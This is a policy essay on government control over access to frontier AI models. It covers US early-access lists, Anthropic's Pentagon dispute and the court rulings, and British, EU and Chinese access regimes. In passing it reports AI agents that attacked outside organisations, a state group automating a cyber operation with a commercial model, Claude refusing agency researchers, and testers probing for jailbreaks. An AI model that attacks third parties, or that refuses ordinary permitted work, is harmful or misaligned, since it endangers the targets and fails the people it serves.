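Suppose two regional banks ask the government for early access to a model that finds flaws in banking software. One bank's chairman has donated to the president's party, and the other's has criticised the president's tariffs. Officials approve the donor's bank within a week and never reply to the critic's. Because the officials have no set criteria or deadline, the critic's bank can't show that politics played any part. Other executives may notice and keep their opinions to themselves, so government control over access could discourage criticism even among companies that officials never turned down.

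No public evidence shows that the administration has used the list this way. There is some reason for concern, though, because the administration has better relations with some developers than with others. McGuire mentioned "deep personal animosity" between the government and Anthropic, and thought it possible that OpenAI or Google would never have received such a letter.

Early access is also commercially valuable. A security company that gets Mythos 5 two weeks before its competitors can scan clients' systems, show them flaws that nobody else has found and sign them to long contracts. Those contracts would still be in force after the company's competitors got the model.

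Developers can also be harmed. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the intervention was "hugely bearish" for investors (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build "when there's a moving target".

A list designed for defenders may leave out independent testers, who don't operate power grids or write banking software. Yet Hurel argues that testers need more access as models become more sophisticated, because jailbreaks and similar weaknesses get harder to find. Foreign testers are especially at risk of losing access. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under the June order its foreign staff would have needed an American licence to continue. If officials also choose which testers get access, those testers will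 have a reason not to publish results that embarrass the government.

### The case for letting defenders go first

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need longer to act on what they find. Suppose a model can detect a flaw in software that controls pumps at 1,000 water companies. The manufacturer needs two weeks to write and test a fix, and the companies need four more to install it. If everyone gets the model on the same day and a criminal finds the flaw within a week, some companies remain vulnerable for five weeks. If defenders get the model six weeks early, the companies can install the fix before the criminal has access to the model.

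A short list of partners is also safer than a long one. If each partner has a 1% chance of letting the model leak, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten partners and 63% with 100. Someone therefore has to turn away organisations that would have used the model well.

There are reasons for the government to decide who else may use a model. Intelligence agencies may know that a company has ties to a foreign military when the developer doesn't. Officials can also compare all the developers' programmes and notice that nobody has checked the software in small hospitals, for example. McGuire thinks the administration was right to conclude that such powerful models need regulation, although he calls its approach reactive and chaotic. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent,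 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The security case for restricting a model's release weakens if attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, because the restriction then mostly delays honest users. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". McGuire guessed in June that freely available models might take about eight months to reach Mythos's level. Axios reported later that month that Chinese systems had matched the best American models in two cybersecurity evaluations, although Hurel maintains that closed models are still better at the most difficult kinds of attack.

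The length of the head start matters too. In the water example, the 13 days of restricted access to GPT-5.6 wouldn't even have given the manufacturer time to finish the fix.

### Signs of defence and signs of favouritism

Officials could describe their list of who may use a model as a security measure whether they wanted to protect hospitals or reward friends, but they would probably run the list differently in each case.

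| What to check | If the aim is defence | If the aim is political control |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Infrastructure operators and makers of widely used software, including small ones and critics of the government | Well-connected companies, whatever they do |
| Models covered | Those that fail a test for dangerous capabilities | Those of developers in dispute with officials |
| Duration | Until a set date, or until the main fixes are out | Open-ended, or extended without explanation |
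| Refusals | A written reason that the applicant can correct, such as weak security | No reason, or no reply |
| Removals | After a leak or a change of ownership | After a lawsuit or public criticism |
| Flaws that partners find | The software's maker learns promptly, and users get the fix | Partners or agencies keep them |
| Independent testers | Some have access and may publish | Only those whom officials trust to stay quiet |

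The American record so far is mixed. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, and officials let defenders use Mythos 5 before they let the public use Fable 5. That order makes sense for defence, because people looking for flaws need the version with fewer safeguards. However, the government has published no criteria for applicants and kept the power to change the Mythos 5 list at any time.

The list of members would be hard to interpret even if the government published it. Large companies run much of the country's critical infrastructure and also employ the most lobbyists, so a list full of them could reflect either an effort to protect infrastructure or political influence. A congressional committee would learn more by comparing the companies that officials admitted with those they didn't. If two water companies of similar size and security got different answers, officials should be able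 to explain why. This comparison would require the government to keep a record of every application, including the ones it never answered.

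## What happens when a developer refuses the state's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of whether an AI developer can refuse a government's terms. Anthropic refused and stayed in business, but lost its defence work. Two federal courts have since reached different results on whether the government's response was lawful.

### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon still gave the company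 a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

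The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide how Claude could be used, and less about any operation the department admitted to planning.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

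### The orders against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred an airline that flew soldiers from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

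Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. Anthropic received the formal letters later, on 4 March. They were dated the day before and designated it under two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it didn't receive the written determination behind one of the designations until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

Judge Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael described Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

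### Two laws and two courts

Congress passed the first law, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it worried that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company challenging an exclusion under the 2018 act can go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a trial court in California.

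| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, unwanted functions, extraction of data or other manipulation of the technology |
| What the designation barred | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Supplying the Pentagon, and contractors' use of Anthropic's products in their work for it |
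| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |

Neither designation covered defence contractors' unrelated business. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for including that business in his announcement, though he never withdrew that part.

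### Why Anthropic won in California

The early ruling was a preliminary injunction, which preserves the status quo while a case continues. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Anthropic could probably prove illegal retaliation. She blocked the two public orders and the section 3252 designation, but she didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers.

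In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, for three main reasons.

The first was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written that Anthropic became a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years and nobody had called the company a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

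Second, the government gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to reply. This mattered because a single meeting could have corrected Michael's basic mistake about the technology. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that each new version must pass the department's own tests.

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company arguing openly over contract terms does not fit the definition. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any.

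By then the government had fallen back on the argument that every AI model is opaque and that it no longer trusted this company. Lin replied that an IT vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier.

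### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI purchases during a war.

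On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, relied heavily on the word "manipulate". Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so in his view it manipulates how the model functions. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, quotes him as calling this a "certainty" and not merely a risk. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant under the 2018 act.

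By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that the company trains Claude and could in theory supply altered updates.

*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes two incidents on which the judges also relied. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lin considered what appear to be the same incidents and viewed them differently. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei later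 confirmed that the company had no objection. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

The D.C. Circuit also found no retaliation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The judges agreed that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures before the exclusion, but they called the error harmless.

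Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act also requires malicious intent. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the courts. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because "adversary", the term in one law, implies bad motives, while "any person", the term in the other, doesn't. But the wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's reasons. Lin also judged the public orders, in which Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal determination and, according to Steptoe, resolved ambiguities in the government's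 favour because national security was at stake.

The majority's interpretation of "manipulate" could affect every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, for example, says it keeps full control over the filters on the models it supplies to the Pentagon. Katsas linked the risk to functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", so a limit both sides have signed should be safer than one still in dispute, although the word "deems" leaves most of that judgement to the department.

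### The position in early December

The Pentagon first gave itself 180 days, until around 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. It later aimed for 30 September, and by early October it had told the BBC that it had stopped using them, including in Project Maven's targeting software.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc (before all its active judges). Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The government's claim is hard to accept, given how many suppliers the majority's reasoning could cover.

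Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. By early December there was no public report of a rehearing decision or a settlement.

In California, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August decision led to a permanent injunction, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reports no further action there.

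The two rulings leave Anthropic free to sell to civilian agencies, and to defence contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude from Pentagon work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Many may drop it earlier to avoid trouble. The government had two overlapping laws to rely on, so it "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe.

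### What rivals did, and what refusal cost

OpenAI extended its contract to classified networks on 27 February, the day of the deadline. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified work. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but no rival company is known to have turned down the classified work.

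A developer's bargaining power depends on how much worse the next-best model would be for the customer. Suppose a department values one company's model at $500 million a year and a rival's at $450 million, and switching costs $100 million once. Rejecting the first company's terms would cost the department $150 million in the first year and $50 million a year after that. If no rival could do the work, it would cost $500 million every year. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests he thought the real cost was low, but it wasn't trivial, since the removal took about seven months.

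Events in April support this view of bargaining power. Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing how to work together on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the department that had just designated Anthropic, was already deploying the model. The government could replace Claude, but it apparently had no good substitute for Mythos then. Even a unique model gives a developer limited protection, though, as the Commerce Department showed in June when it used export controls against Anthropic.

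Easily available substitutes also weaken the Pentagon's case for the designation, because a department that can switch to another supplier has less need to declare the first one a security risk.

Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Two billion dollars would have been about 22% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but only 3% of the reported rate in July. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Unlike a start-up that depends on defence work, Anthropic had enough other customers to afford to refuse.

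### Should elected governments decide?

One side argues that voters choose the people who decide how the country fights, and that nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

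In November the institute urged the full court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Presumably the institute thinks private companies should have less control over more dangerous technologies.

The best evidence for this side is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role beyond its usage policy, and the call would have loosened an existing ban. Still, the Pentagon was right to dislike the idea, because a supplier that grants exceptions case by case takes part in operational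 decisions.

The argument shows that a company shouldn't direct military operations, but not that it must sell its product for every operation. When Anthropic declined to supply Claude for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still build them with another model. A refusal amounts to a veto only if there are no substitutes, and Hegseth himself said there were many.

Refusing one department is also different from refusing the elected government as a whole. If Congress debated and approved a use of AI, a company that refused would be opposing a democratic decision. But an all-lawful-uses clause also covers uses that Congress has never considered, and the department's own lawyers make most of the decisions about those.

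### May a supplier say no?

The other side says that a supplier may decline to sell, and that the government abuses its power when it punishes the supplier beyond ending the contract. Supporters from across the political spectrum include the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-market Cato Institute, 149 former judges, and a group of retired senior officers and former civilian heads of the military services. Dean Ball, who had earlier advised the Trump White House on AI, joined a brief with the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

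This principle requires a clear idea of where ending a contract stops and punishment begins. The government's measures against Anthropic ranged from routine to extreme:

- **Ending the contract and removing Claude from the Pentagon's own systems.** Anthropic didn't dispute the department's right to do this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition.
- **Barring contractors from using Claude in defence work.** This can be justified, because a subcontractor might build the model into a weapon after the department has stopped buying it. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could deal with this problem, and she noted that Michael's memo never mentioned it.
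- **Ordering civilian agencies to stop using Claude.** A housing regulator that drafts letters with the model has no connection to either of the disputed uses.
- **Barring defence contractors from all business with Anthropic.** No law allowed this, as the government conceded.

The last two measures are punishment. The D.C. Circuit's ruling covers only the Pentagon's own supply chain, so even a final government victory in that case would not justify them.

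A private customer may drop any supplier it doesn't trust, but the First Amendment limits the government's freedom to drop one for criticising it. Defenders of the government might argue that trust is hard to maintain with a company that criticises its customer in the newspapers. At a hearing in California, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

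Anthropic won its retaliation claim in California because it had argued in public. Doing so probably made the government's reaction worse, but it also gave the company its best legal defence. A developer that refused the same terms quietly would have no speech to protect, and its good intentions wouldn't help under the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of the 2018 act.

A right to refuse should also be tested on a less sympathetic company. Congress might authorise a war, for example, and the owner of an AI company, who admires the enemy's leader, might refuse to let the military use the company's model to translate intercepted messages. Under the supplier's principle, he would still be entitled to refuse. The government would then have to buy from a competitor or, if none existed, compel him under a statute with its own conditions and procedures. Some soldiers might die in the meantime. Anyone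 who defends the right to refuse has to accept that risk, which is much smaller when several suppliers can do the work.

### When the law lags behind the technology

The developer's case for refusing is strongest when a use is lawful only because legislators haven't yet addressed it, as with the government's bulk purchases of personal data. An appeal to democratic authority has little force when the legislature hasn't decided whether to allow the use.

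But a company that fills the gap is still making a political choice for everyone else. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly a claim about his product, and a manufacturer usually knows better than its customers what its product can't do reliably. The Pentagon tests models itself and might disagree, but it should still want the warning. His objection to mass surveillance, however, was a judgement about what kind of country America should be. Anthropic's engineers know what Claude can do with a location database, but they have no special authority to say how much privacy Americans should give up for security.

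A limit based on reliability should therefore end when tests show that a model is reliable enough, while one based on a gap in the law should end when Congress fills the gap, even if the company dislikes the result.

Until Congress acts, one company's refusal protects people only from the agency's use of that company's model, because the agency can turn to a rival. Developers could jointly insist on the same limits, but competitors that agree on terms of sale may break antitrust law. Anthropic's refusal still made the gap in surveillance law much better known, and it produced hundreds of pages of court records that Congress can use.

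## How other governments obtain access

The United States can put pressure on the leading AI developers because most of them are American. Other governments have less leverage over them. Britain relies on voluntary agreements, while the European Union has a legal power to inspect models in its market. China has capable developers of its own and several ways of influencing them. France has bought from a domestic developer, and a group of companies in Britain wants to build a national model.

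### What Britain's memoranda promise

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published memoranda of understanding with three developers in 2025. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025), the two sides agreed to continue research with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, into the capabilities and risks of AI systems, but Anthropic didn't promise access to any model.

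OpenAI's commitments are just as loose. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, and joint projects in areas such as justice and defence. The parties also support "sovereign AI in the UK", which they define as Britain continuing to do critical research and taking an active part in developing the technology, a definition it could meet without controlling any models.

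Google DeepMind promised the most. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, the company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. British scientists also get priority access to its research tools, including AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for weather forecasting. The memorandum runs for 36 months. It doesn't define "priority", which could mean getting a model before other testers, more computing time, or faster replies from the company.

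None of the three memoranda is legally binding, so ministers couldn't go to court if Google gave AISI a model late. Each leaves room for separate binding agreements, which could include a contract to keep a test secret. The published promises still have some political value, because a company that openly broke one would find it harder to regain the government's trust.

DSIT also tried to keep cooperation separate from purchasing. The DeepMind memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in future competitions for government work. This separation may be hard to maintain, because a company that already works with a department learns what the department wants. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic describes the project as building on its own memorandum. This doesn't suggest that the choice was improper.

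Australia has taken the same route. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic in April.

### When Washington asked to go first

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. An American official explained that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

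Earlier that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it had made that model available only to organisations in the United States. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the American policy covered every new model, presumably US agencies had finished with Astra first, or OpenAI had not followed the policy.

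*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the news on 11 October that access had returned. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, and ministers didn't say whether that model was among those they had secured. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

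He said of the arrangement that a country dependent on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

American priority can make a foreign government's test less useful even if it only delays the test. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release. If American agencies have exclusive access for the first 30 days, British testers have only 10 days to find problems, and the developer must fix them in whatever time remains.

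There is a reasonable case for the American policy, because a model that is good at breaking into computers endangers American systems as soon as it leaks, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. But AISI was a long-standing partner, and in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, the two countries had promised to advance the partnership between AISI and the American testing centre. They could have tested the models at the same time, under agreed security rules.

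### Would a British law help?

In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, and that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

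Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer would weigh its British sales against the cost of complying and any orders from the US government. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so some developers might delay releasing their models in Britain.

Britain can also offer developers useful testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and some American evaluators use its testing software, Inspect. A company that wants to find flaws in its models has a reason to work with good testers, but that reason is weaker when its own government objects, as the events of September showed.

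### The EU's power to inspect

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose AI models (Article 91) and to evaluate the models themselves (Article 92). The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

The Commission may not evaluate any model it likes. European Commission's *Article 92*, the consolidated text of the law, gives two grounds:

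- The information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to assess whether the developer has complied with the Act.
- The AI Office wants to investigate "systemic risks", broadly meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. An alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists is the main example of what might prompt this.

Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

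The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to ask for source code, the model's weights, the systems that host the model, and the same levels of access as the developer's own employees. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation, but the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months.

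The Commission may also make the developer turn off logging of what the testers do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model to pass, but the developer also can't check whether testers have used the model for something else. The danger is smaller than it would be with the National Security Agency, because the regulation limits access to what is appropriate for the evaluation and the Commission isn't a spy agency.

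### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The office sent one set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In the other, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release.

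The Commission later confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had attacked outside organisations. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, inadequate safeguards can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

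These were requests for information, not for the models themselves. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover a model that is still in testing. A Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but said they do if the model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies may challenge that interpretation. Even if they lose, the Commission would have no general right to see every model before release.

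Documents also have limits as evidence. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers largely decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and needn't disclose these as decisions. Lena wants a public list of such choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### A published power and a classified threshold

RUSI's Louise Marie Hurel calls the contrast between the European and American approaches "the heart of the matter". A developer can work out from Article 92 when the Commission may ask for its model, but the American threshold is classified.

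| | Britain | European Union | United States (June 2026 order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Published law | Voluntary scheme |
| What opens the way to access | The developer's consent | Insufficient information or a suspected systemic risk | A classified test of cyber capabilities, and the developer's consent |
| Timing | Before release | Mainly once the model is on the market | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
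| Legal penalty for refusing | None | A fine | None under the order |
| Purpose of access | Testing and research | Stated in each request | Left to an unpublished framework |

A developer can more easily challenge a government's power when the rules for using it are published. If the Commission asked for a model's weights to investigate a copyright complaint, the developer could argue in court that the request went beyond its stated purpose. A developer that objects to an American request has no published rule to cite, and may worry about what officials will do outside the scheme.

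The American approach also has advantages. The government gets models earlier, and developers may speak more openly to an agency that can't fine them. Hurel says companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. But the United States could keep its test questions secret and still publish its legal grounds and procedures, as the EU does.

The two systems could also conflict. In June, Washington barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. If it did the same with a model the Commission was demanding access to, the developer might have to break either US or EU rules. It could withdraw the model from Europe, but that wouldn't necessarily end an investigation into what the model had already done there.

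### China: influence and access

Chinese officials have at least four formal ways to influence AI developers, but that influence does not necessarily give them privileged use of the developers' models.

- **Party committees.** The Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three members, and Chinese company law requires firms to support its activities. A committee at an AI developer may hear about a new model early and influence who gets promoted. The law doesn't give it a right to take a copy.
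- **Small shareholdings with special rights.** In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and with it the right to appoint one of three directors. A director can learn about and object to company plans. Observers mostly connect these stakes with control over online content.
- **Filing before release.** Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the service could shape public opinion. They must also explain their training data to inspectors and give technical help. This is the clearest case of evaluation access in China, though much of the testing concerns forbidden political content.
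- **Intelligence law.** Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Intelligence officers could cite it when asking for an unreleased model, and a company would have little hope of resisting in court. But the existence of the duty doesn't prove that they have asked.

The evidence that the Chinese state uses domestic models is stronger than the evidence that it gets them on special terms. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the developer DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and pointed to the many references to the company in military procurement records. However, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download them, including the military. The procurement records therefore don't establish that the military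 received anything early or in a less restricted form.

Chinese state hackers have also carried out an operation without a domestic model. Hurel cites Anthropic's account of a state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and software the group had built around it.

As long as Chinese companies release their best models openly, the state's main possible advantage is seeing them before publication. If developers started keeping their strongest models private, the state's influence over them would matter much more, because it would be well placed to get models that nobody else had. Outsiders would also find it even harder to tell whether it had done so.

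### What allies lost in June

On 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed his order on early access, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos. Hurel interprets this partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Ten days after the announcement, allied users lost access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos, and to Fable 5. American institutions were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit soon after the order but, according to Hurel, didn't discuss it.

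The restrictions probably did little immediate harm. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have depended on it, and the restrictions ended within three weeks. The greater harm was to confidence that access would last. A hospital can't safely build an essential service on a model that a foreign official may withdraw within hours, unless it keeps a substitute ready.

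Withdrawing access later could do more harm, because governments are coming to rely on these models. Narayan said that frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in two British government pilots, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A government that used one foreign model to scan all its systems would lose part of its defences if it lost access to that model.

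Some companies have tried to reassure foreign customers. Microsoft, for example, has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. The promise has some value, but a lawsuit can take months, and the service might be down in the meantime.

### Do national models reduce dependence?

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. It lets the armed forces and associated public bodies, such as the atomic energy commission, use Mistral's models and services on infrastructure under French control. In Britain, a coalition of companies including the defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK (part of a French group) has announced that it will design what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

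Owning a model protects a country against only some kinds of interruption. If France holds a copy of a Mistral model and runs it on its own machines, no foreign official can switch it off remotely. However, Mistral depends on chips from the American company Nvidia. An American ban on exporting those chips would leave France with the models it already had but make their successors much harder to train.

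Location alone doesn't make a developer sovereign. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google LLC of California was the party to the British memorandum.

A national model may also be worse. If it is eight months behind the best American model, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it can complete tasks only a quarter as long. That may not matter for translating documents, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in software before an attacker does. One sensible compromise is to use the best foreign model for most work and keep a domestic or openly available one ready for essential services. This costs more, and staff need to practise switching.

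A government that backs a domestic developer can also recreate the privileged relationship that allies dislike between the US government and American developers. The French state is a customer of Mistral and, through the public investment bank Bpifrance, a shareholder, so it has reasons to want Mistral to succeed that are unrelated to the safety of its models. The European Commission, not France, evaluates general-purpose models under the AI Act, which gives some protection against this conflict of interest.

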